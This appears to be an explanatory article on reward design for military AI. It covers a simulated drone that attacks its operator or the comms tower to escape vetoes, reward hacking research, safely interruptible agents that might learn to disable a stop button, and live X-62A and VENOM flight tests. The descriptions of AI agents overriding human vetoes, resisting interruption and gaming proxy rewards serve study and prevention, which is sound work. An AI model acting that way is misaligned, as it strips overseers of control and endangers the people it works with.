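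These sums depend on two details that Hamilton left out. The first is whether a veto locks the weapon. If it is only a message, the drone can ignore it, fire and earn 100 without attacking the operator. The second is whether the weapon can fire without approval. If it stays locked until someone approves the strike, the drone earns 0 after killing the operator. Killing the operator therefore earns the drone more only if a veto locks the weapon and silence counts as consent. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human "go" for each strike, which is why The War Zone asked whether it had somehow been able to rewrite its own limits.

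Requiring approval for every strike would remove the incentive to silence the operator, but it would create an incentive to get more approvals, since the drone could score only with approved strikes. If the operator relies on the drone's reports to decide, training could favour reports that make a doubtful target look like a missile site.

### What the simulator would have to contain

The simplest simulated operator is a line of code that answers yes or no, which the drone can't attack. To make the first attack possible, a programmer would have to give the operator a position on the map, let the drone aim at it, and make a hit end the vetoes. The flight would also have to continue afterwards, or the drone would never collect the extra points. The second attack requires a tower that the drone can destroy and a rule that vetoes pass through it. A general-purpose combat simulator might already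 contain much of this, since it may treat every vehicle and building as a possible target, but in a simulator written for the task, somebody would have to add it deliberately.

The agent must also discover the attack by chance. Suppose it picks targets from a list of twelve: the ten sites, the operator and the tower. If one choice in ten is random, each choice has a 1-in-120 chance of being a random shot at the operator. Over ten choices, the chance of at least one such shot is about 8%. In thousands of training flights this would happen hundreds of times, and flights in which it happened early would score far above the average, which is enough for Q-learning to learn the attack.

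This is much harder to discover if the agent has to steer. If the operator is 20 cells behind the drone on a grid, the chance that 20 random moves all go the right way is about one in a trillion. Roundabout routes improve the odds, but the policy keeps steering the drone back towards the missile sites, where it has learned to score. An agent like this might train for years without learning how the operator's death affects its score.

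A drone makes all of these discoveries during training. With frozen weights, it might do something unforeseen in an unfamiliar situation, but it would not work out mid-mission that killing its operator earns more reward. If it had learned this during training, the simulator would have recorded the operator's death in flight after flight. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that one of her first reactions was "this is why we test". Testers would find it harder to notice that a drone had learned to exaggerate its sensor reports.

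### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Hamilton's drone has the wrong main reward. Engineers can also go wrong with the extra rewards that they add to speed up learning, as with the patrol drone that shuttles back and forth beside its last checkpoint. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based bonuses avoid this problem. The bonus for a move from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

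F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole flight, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out, as long as the potential is 0 where the flight ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which is set before the agent acts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

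For the patrol drone, the potential could be −0.5 times the number of moves to the nearest uninspected checkpoint, and 0 once none is left. One move from the last checkpoint, the potential is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, flying in earns a bonus of 0.5 plus 1 point for the inspection. Stepping away earns −0.4, and stepping back earns 0.55. However long the drone shuttles back and forth, its discounted bonuses never total more than 0.5, and it misses the point for the inspection. Under the earlier bonus, shuttling was worth almost 2.4. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) state that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero.

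Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but an engineer has to check it against that task. The guarantee also does not cover how quickly the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit.

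Bonuses of this kind can't correct Hamilton's drone because, under the theorem, they preserve whatever ranking the main reward produces. If silencing the operator earns 100 and obedience earns 50, the gap is still 50 with any such bonus.

### When two rewards disagree

Researchers call the reward that the designers meant the "true" reward and the one they wrote down the "proxy". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J for a policy's expected return. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ for which

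J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Some changes of policy raise the score but make the result worse, such as switching from obeying the operator to killing the operator.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never contradicts the true reward, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value can also cause trouble. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the kitchen is worth 3. The kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together, yet the proxy gives those two rooms twice its score.

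Safe simplifications become impossible once the agent may choose at random. Suppose two rewards never contradict each other and neither treats all policies as equal. They must then share a best policy, A, and a worst policy, Z. The agent could toss a weighted coin before each flight to choose between A and Z. Suppose some other policy, B, is exactly as good as a coin that picks A 30% of the time under the true reward, but as good as one that picks A 70% of the time under the proxy. A fair coin would then beat B on the true reward and lose to it on the proxy, so the rewards would contradict each other. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that make a fresh random choice at each step, and it still holds if only near-best policies count. With a finite list of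 policies, some proxy always ranks them differently from the true reward without ever contradicting it. Even then, there may be no way to simplify the true reward by ignoring some differences between policies while keeping the rest of the ranking.

The theorem means that nobody can certify a simplified reward as safe for every possible policy, but it does not show how often an agent will go wrong. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never find the offending policies, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict".

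*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. An agent is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. For a drone that attacks missile sites, the base could be the record of human crews. A drone that kills its operator would do worse than the crews and count as reward hacking, but one that wastes a few missiles and still outperforms them would not, even if a better policy exists.

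### Reward hacking in experiments

The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners in 2016. It went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Scharre's favourite is a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to run away endlessly because there was no penalty for leaving the play area. These cases prove that reward hacking happens, but people retell them because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how common it is.

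Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations, trained agents on those rewards and measured the results with the intended rewards. They also varied how capable the agents were, mainly by making the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. The table gives one example from each simulation.

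| Simulation | Intended goal | Reward in training | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Short journeys and gentle acceleration | High average speed | Stopped cars from joining the highway |
| Epidemic | Balance health, the economy and politics | The same without the political cost | Imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, at a higher total cost |
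| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | High game score | Survive while shooting as little as possible | Flew better and did well on both measures |

The highway result is easy to reproduce with rough numbers. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops on the ramp, the average is about 28.6, counting its speed of 0. The reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passengers never arrive. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, and only larger ones found the higher-scoring solution, so a developer who had tested only a small network would have missed the problem.

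The true reward also fell when Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent set its acceleration in finer steps, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they tested, so a proxy that usually agrees with the real goal can still mislead an agent.

The figure of five in nine is not a general rate, because Pan and colleagues chose both the faulty rewards and the true ones. A patient who cares more about health than money might prefer the larger network's insulin doses. The highway case is more convincing, because hardly anyone would defend leaving passengers stuck on a ramp.

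They also tested whether software could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, mediocre policy. A perfect detector would always rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half of the time. Each detector did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

Riverraid, the closest of the four simulations to air combat, produced a different kind of failure. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, so they survived without firing a shot. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classifies exploiting such bugs as one of six kinds of reward hacking, separate from badly chosen proxies and interference with the reward mechanism. The distinction matters because developers can fix a simulator bug without changing the reward.

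The AlphaDogfight finals may include two military cases: Falco's head-on attacks and the Lockheed agent's habit of breaking off at close range.

### Stopping an agent without teaching it to resist

The drone in Hamilton's story attacks its operator because the operator's vetoes lowered its score. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how people can repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to prevent this. They assume that the reward is correct. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

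Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a different policy takes over, such as "stop" or "fly home". The agent should keep learning which actions would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa move their estimates towards slightly different targets:

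Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses a_next, the action the agent actually takes.

Suppose a drone is approaching a site. In the next state, a strike is worth 10 and turning for home is worth 0, and the operator forces the drone home half of the time. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning's target is always 9. Sarsa's target is 9 when the drone strikes and 0 when it is forced home, so its estimate settles at about 4.5. If another site is worth 6 and nobody interrupts the drone there, a drone trained with Sarsa will learn to choose that site, while one trained with Q-learning will not. The Sarsa drone could also learn to disable the operator's button. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa, updating it with the action that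 the agent's own policy would have chosen, solves this.

Their proof for Q-learning applies only if the set of states is finite, every state is reachable, and the agent keeps trying every action in each one. The button therefore can't work every time during training. It has to fail sometimes, but less and less often, so that the agent finds out what the forbidden action would have earned. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but no air force would accept them with live missiles. The proof also doesn't cover PPO, the algorithm behind Falco, which resembles Sarsa in that it learns from what actually happened next.

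The veto in Hamilton's story is part of the task, unlike an interruption. When the operator vetoes a strike, the weapon locks, the site survives and the drone misses out on 10 points. Q-learning would not help, because even the best available action is worth less while the operator is alive. With an interruption, the Q-learning drone still values a forbidden strike at 10 points. It expects 100 points with or without the operator, so attacking the operator would only waste time. But its reward is still wrong, so it will try to strike every site and the operator will have to stop it each time.

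Orseau and Armstrong mention an easier method, which is to train the agent without interruptions and introduce them only after its policy is frozen. This suits weapons, since a frozen policy can't learn to resist interruption. But an interruption may leave the drone in a situation that never came up in training, such as halfway home with its missiles unused, and the drone may behave badly when it regains control.

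### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to learn the reward from human judgement. People compare recordings of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the agent trains with those predictions as its reward. The reviewers don't need to write down everything they care about. They would presumably prefer other recordings to one in which the drone kills its operator, even if nobody had thought of a rule against it.

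The learned reward is still a proxy, however, and agents have exploited such proxies. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a paper on training language models from human preferences, describes the general problem with a simple formula:

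r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the behaviour is, s is an irrelevant feature that reviewers like, and α is the weight on q. Suppose s is how smooth the flying looks, and α is 0.6. A careful mission with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets 0.62. A worse but smoother one, with q = 0.5 and s = 1, gets 0.70, so training would favour it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to produce a policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy separately before anyone deploys it. They acknowledged in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

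Feedback can also repair a faulty reward instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that optimises the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. That rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but if the reference policy is mediocre, the proof guarantees only mediocre performance.

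Hard constraints are a second remedy. The War Zone asked why Hamilton's drone lost points for attacking its own side when its designers could have made the attack impossible, for example with a geofence, a boundary that the software stops the drone from crossing or firing across. A constraint has an advantage over a penalty because no amount of reward can outweigh it. The penalty of 60 is enough to deter the drone when there are ten missile sites, but with twenty, obedience earns 100 points and killing the operator earns 200 − 60 = 140.

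With constraints, as with penalties, designers have to think of each forbidden act in advance. A rule against firing on the operator and the tower would not stop the drone from flying behind a hill, out of radio contact. Designers could forbid any flight outside radio contact, but an enemy could then make the drone abandon its mission by jamming the radio. Constraints also rely on measurements, so a geofence fails if the drone is wrong about its own position. Enforcing a geofence in flight takes separate software that checks each command.

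A third approach is to make the agent uncertain about the reward. Pan and colleagues suggest training against a range of possible rewards, which may prevent an agent from fitting too closely to any one of them. Suppose the designers consider two rewards. The first gives 10 for every destroyed site, while under the second, approved strikes earn 10 and vetoed ones lose 30. Obedience earns 50 under both. Silencing the operator and striking all ten sites earns 100 under the first but −100 under the second. If the second has probability p, that strategy earns 100 − 200p on average, so obedience is better whenever p is above one-quarter.

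This works only if a reward close to the true one is on the list and has enough weight. At p = 0.2, the drone would still kill its operator. Designers could have it maximize its worst-case reward instead of its average reward, and it would then obey however small p was. But if they added a third possibility, that the sites are decoys among houses and every strike earns −10, obedience could earn −50. Staying on the ground earns 0 under all three rewards, so the drone would never take off.

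## From simulator to fighter jet: the X-62A and VENOM flights

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents flew only in simulation. In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began letting agents fly a real fighter, with a safety pilot aboard who could switch them off and take control. These flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the programme that the trials had served as a prelude to. They provide some of the best public evidence on whether behaviour learned in a simulator carries over to a combat aircraft, but most of that evidence comes from press statements and interviews and contains few measurements.

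### How an agent reaches the controls

The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The school had long used it to imitate other aircraft. A computer takes the pilot's stick movement, calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond, and moves the X-62A's control surfaces to match. For example, if a stick movement would roll an F-16 at 200 degrees per second but a large drone at 40, the computer imitates the drone by moving the surfaces just far enough to roll the X-62A at 40 degrees per second.

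Before the ACE flights, the Air Force modernised this system and added a Lockheed Martin computer architecture that can host autonomy software from different organisations (Breaking Defense, 2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, reports that ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so its flight control computer corrects it constantly, and moving the stick only tells that computer what the pilot wants. The agents relied on this computer too, so they had to learn to manoeuvre but not to keep the aircraft stable.

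APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), the software that connects agents to the aircraft. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," APL's technical lead said in a press release from the laboratory. APL also built the simulated weapons, put training rules and safety protocols into software, and set up the links that kept the pilots and ground team informed.

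The X-62A also has an older system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI flights. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots", yet every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That rating reflects confidence in the safety trips, which would have protected the aircraft regardless of how good the agent was.

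The protection also restricts what an agent can do. The USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* gives limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g with the simulation system engaged. These slides predate the modernisation, so the limits may have changed. If similar limits still applied, the long 9 g turns in Falco's last fight against Banger would have tripped the system almost at once.

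### December 2022: the first flights

AI agents first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flight tests, which ACE shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on long-range combat. ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, and fought simulated opponents at close range. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

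In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the team had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not specify the differences, which could have been small errors in how fast the aircraft rolled or slowed down, or manoeuvres that no longer worked. These would have very different implications for transfer from simulation to flight.

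Because the enemy and the weapons existed only in software, the flights mainly tested whether the agents could handle a real airframe and engine. Even that may have been easier than it would be in an ordinary fighter. The 412th Test Wing lists the F-16 as the aircraft the X-62A was imitating in these tests, so the X-62A's computers may have been making it follow a mathematical model of an F-16. If that model resembled the one in the training simulator, the engineers had narrowed the sim-to-real gap by making the aircraft behave more like the simulator.

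### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA called this the first dogfighting test of its kind with real aircraft. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

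The speed is probably the combined closing speed of two jets flying at about 600 miles per hour each. At that rate the gap between them shrinks by 1,760 feet every second, so aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would hit each other in 1.1 seconds. Even an alert safety pilot, who needs a few tenths of a second to react, would have little time to recognize a mistake and steer away. Safety pilots are therefore most useful for faults that develop slowly, and the crew depended mostly on software limits and on keeping the aircraft well apart to protect against sudden ones.

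The spacing also changed the agents' task. Falco's head-on attacks had depended on getting much closer than 2,000 feet. Under the contest's gun formula, an aircraft that approaches at a steady speed and breaks off at 2,000 feet deals only 16% of the damage available in the pass, so a real-world version of Falco would have lost most of the benefit of a head-on attack. The flights therefore can't show whether that tactic works outside the simulator.

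Kohler reports that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. This is a good result, but it covers only the pilots' own decisions and does not rule out that an automatic safety trip disengaged an agent. The Air Force has not published the number of dogfights, so nobody outside the programme can turn the result into a rate.

The evidence on training rules has a similar weakness, since it consists of claims by the organisations that ran the tests. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told reporters that "trust" in ACE meant compliance with the written norms that human pilots follow. He added that the agents had behaved in some ways that the team did not expect. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI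 dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video stating that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's programme update, which describes new methods for training and testing agents on collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear lines of fire. A table listing the rules, the opportunities to break them and the actual violations would be much stronger evidence.

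Officials withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, came closest to revealing it in December 2023, when he described a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop. He did not say whether he meant real flights or simulations. His qualification about the test's structure is important because starting positions or scoring can favour either side.

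Kendall attributed the AI's wins to speed, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond. A microsecond greatly exaggerates the speed of an agent like Falco, which seems to have adjusted its controls only about ten times a second. Falco also seems to have won at least as much because of its aim as because of its speed.

### Retraining between flights

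Official statements usually describe the agents as "AI" or "machine learning" without naming the training method. Shield AI's case study, *Autonomy for the World*, describes RL in simulators that ran day and night and completed millions of dogfights a day. The agents met increasingly capable opponents in a league, much as Falco had. Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that ACE's AI had taught itself through "billions" of simulations, and the article describes a system of rewards. RL was therefore probably common in the programme, but the public record does not establish that every agent was trained with it. Search mentions a team from the Air Force and MIT that prepared a new type of neural network for live flight within six months. MIT researchers had previously trained networks of that type by imitation, so using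 a neural network doesn't prove that a developer used RL.

Shield AI expected its agents to pass tests in a simulator before they flew. They had to kill the opponent in more than 90% of the fights they started with the advantage and die in fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. The company also set limits that would stop a fight if crossed, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. It aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, a more cautious phrase than the "never" in DARPA's video.

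The clearest published example of a problem in flight also comes from Shield AI. Test pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the target, and engineers added this limit to the agent's training. Shield AI does not give the actual rule, but suppose the agent could close at no more than one-tenth of the distance per second. At 3,000 feet it could close at 300 feet per second, and at 1,000 feet at only 100, so it would always be at least ten seconds from a collision. The company credits the change in training with immediate improvements in precision and safety.

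Shield AI presents the episode as evidence that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". The problem may lie more in the reward than in the simulator. The agent presumably closed too fast in training as well, where its score did not discourage this enough. The flight was useful because a person in the aircraft objected. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team had written a similar preference into its rewards by hand.

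Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent could have won with turns that would have damaged a real F-16, so those early victories are a poor guide to how the same agents would have performed in a real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

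The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Most of these changes were probably to the surrounding software rather than the agents, because retraining a neural network changes its weights but not necessarily any code. Valpiani told Defense One that engineers had uploaded changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off, and that crews could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

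This speed is a great advantage in development because a team can find a fault in the morning, retrain the agent and test the correction on its next flight. But the 21 flights were therefore not repeated trials of one policy. They show that engineers who can watch an agent, correct it and try again can get it to fly a fighter safely under test conditions. To find out how well an unaltered policy from the simulator would have done, engineers would have to fly the first version repeatedly and compare each flight with a simulated one from the same starting position. Even 21 flights by a single agent with no interventions would leave considerable doubt, because an agent that needed rescuing on 13% of its flights would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 21 without help.

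Simulated weapons can also hide the kind of simulator artefact that had worried Javorsek. A real flight will expose a fault in the simulator's aerodynamics, but it may not expose a fault in the gun model, because software still decides whether a shot has hit. An agent that learned to exploit such a fault in the simulator could continue to score with it in real flight.

### Later flights on the X-62A

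On 2 May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the aircraft manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The team had been preparing since April, and APL had checked the safety and training rules in software. The flight showed how much confidence the Air Force had in its safety arrangements, but one rehearsed demonstration adds little to the evidence on transfer from simulator to aircraft. Kendall has said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a multibillion-dollar programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.

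The X-62A later tested other kinds of software. In September 2024, with a human at the controls, it tested the protective system that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project in which agents tried to evade missiles. The missiles and the warnings were simulated. The agents responded to data that the test system supplied, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says that the AI "detected" the missile. The project did not test whether the agents could find a real missile with a real sensor.

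A crew of two took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, participants told Aerospace America. At least five agents took part in about six flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) counts over 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". The head of the company's Skunk Works division said the agents pulled just under 6 g and needed no pilot intervention, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*.

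None of these accounts gives the share of missiles that the agents evaded. The participants said they wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would behave as expected in the air, and they concluded that the agents did. They said the evasion rate was not the point, partly because evasion was impossible in some scenarios. The pilots mostly saw the same manoeuvres as in the simulator, although some did not resemble standard technique. One agent pushed into a turn so hard that the crew floated out of their seats, where a human would normally have banked and pulled. This may have been a sensible way to escape or a habit that the reward happened to allow. An evasion rate for each type of manoeuvre would help to distinguish the two.

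Have Remy did include the right kind of measurement. Lockheed Martin's engineers tried out algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, and they could recreate on their own computers what happened in the air. Until the results are published, outsiders cannot judge whether the word "robust" is justified, and it remains the developer's assessment of its own product.

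HAVE HEAT, a series of tests in April 2026, addressed a different gap. In ACE, an agent did not have to find its opponent. Search explains that it received data about the other aircraft directly, in fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits per second that software has to interpret first. In HAVE HEAT, the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor pod it carried to intercept a T-38 training jet. Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing, confirms the tests for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, that humans had locked on to the targets in earlier tests and that the AI now did so itself.

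This is an advance because infrared data is incomplete, unlike a perfect stream of positions. A passive sensor measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, and Search notes that the sensor can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. An agent that copes with these limits handles a small part of the partial observability that a human pilot faces.

The total of 27 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The agent was very reliable if it made 28 attempts, but failed more often than it succeeded if it made 60. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the T-38 tried to escape or confuse the sensor, either. Getting behind a cooperative target is much easier than getting behind a pilot who turns, hides in front of the sun or releases flares. This evidence doesn't fully support Lockheed Martin's claim that its AI can "effectively and reliably" get from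 sensor data to action.

A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an outside company's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The Air Force is installing a new radar and plans to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

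### VENOM: agents in standard fighters

The Air Force has only one X-62A, so it is converting ordinary F-16s as well. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, which the Air Force runs with DARPA. An added kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and uses a switch to give it control or take control back.

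An agent in a VENOM aircraft has to fly a fleet F-16 as it is, without a simulation system that can make the jet follow a chosen model. VENOM also has several aircraft, and individual jets differ in engine wear, weight and calibration. Engineers who spend years with one test aircraft can gradually fit both the simulator and the agent to its peculiarities. If an agent developed on one VENOM aircraft flew the others equally well without retraining, that would be better evidence of transfer than another successful flight on the X-62A.

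The move also gives up some of the X-62A's advantages. DARPA says the switch makes testing safe and reliable, but its announcement does not describe an equivalent of the X-62A's 200 monitored limits. The switch protects the crew only if the pilot notices a problem in time, and during a close pass between fighters the pilot has about a second to do so. DARPA has reported that the agent can fly the aircraft but has not yet published results on how well it flies.

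The sensors will also create new difficulties for the agents. Search describes a plan to build the VENOM agents' picture of the battle from the aircraft's own equipment. Warning receivers can report threats that do not exist. When an aircraft loses satellite navigation, it may have to rely on an inertial system, which estimates position from the aircraft's own motion and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour at that rate, the agent's estimate of its position, and any software boundary based on it, could be off by about 2,400 feet, more than the distance between the two jets in their closest reported pass in 2023.

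DARPA intends to use the VENOM fleet next in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the DARPA official in charge, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war and whether people can trust it. He told reporters in 2024 that no procedure existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. This is one reason every agent in these tests flew with a human who could switch it off.

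## Drone racing: measuring transfer from simulation to the real world

Military programmes rarely publish figures showing how well a policy transfers from a simulator to a real aircraft, but researchers who build racing drones do. They report lap times, crashes and comparisons with the simulator, and their small quadcopters (aircraft with four propellers) are cheap enough to crash many times. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues note in *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on a drone that won an international championship, that such fast flight also has obvious military uses in both attack and defence.

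### Swift and the three champions

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races using only its own sensors and computer. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked.

Swift had to estimate its own position using a camera and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. This running estimate drifted, especially when speed blurred the picture, so a neural network detected the corners of the square gates that marked the course. Swift calculated its position from these corners and a map of the gates. A Kalman filter, which weights estimates by how uncertain they are, then used the result to correct the drift.

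The policy was a small network with two layers of 128 neurons. Its 31 inputs were the drone's estimated position, speed and attitude, the positions of the next gate's corners, and the policy's previous command. Its outputs were a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives, and conventional software turned these into motor signals. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones at once. Training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes on one workstation, whereas a single low-level policy for Lockheed Martin's simulated F-16 had taken up to a month.

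The reward had four parts. At each step, the drone earned points for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. It lost points for jerky commands, and it lost 5 points for crashing, which also ended the episode. The reward for getting closer works much like a potential-based bonus, so the drone can't gain points by flying back and forth.

A policy trained only in this simulator flew poorly on the real drone, so the team corrected the simulator. They flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras around the arena recorded the drone's exact position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and with Swift's own estimates of its position. One model estimated the errors in the simulated physics by averaging those at the five most similar recorded moments. Another learned the range of likely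 errors in Swift's position estimates, so the simulator could produce a different plausible error on each run. After 20 million more training steps with these corrections, the policy was ready to race. A second round of corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

The three human champions had a week to practise on the 75-metre course, with drones of the same weight, shape and power. Each race lasted three laps.

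| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. The wins alone are weak evidence that it was the better racer, since an evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five. The lap times are stronger evidence that it was faster.

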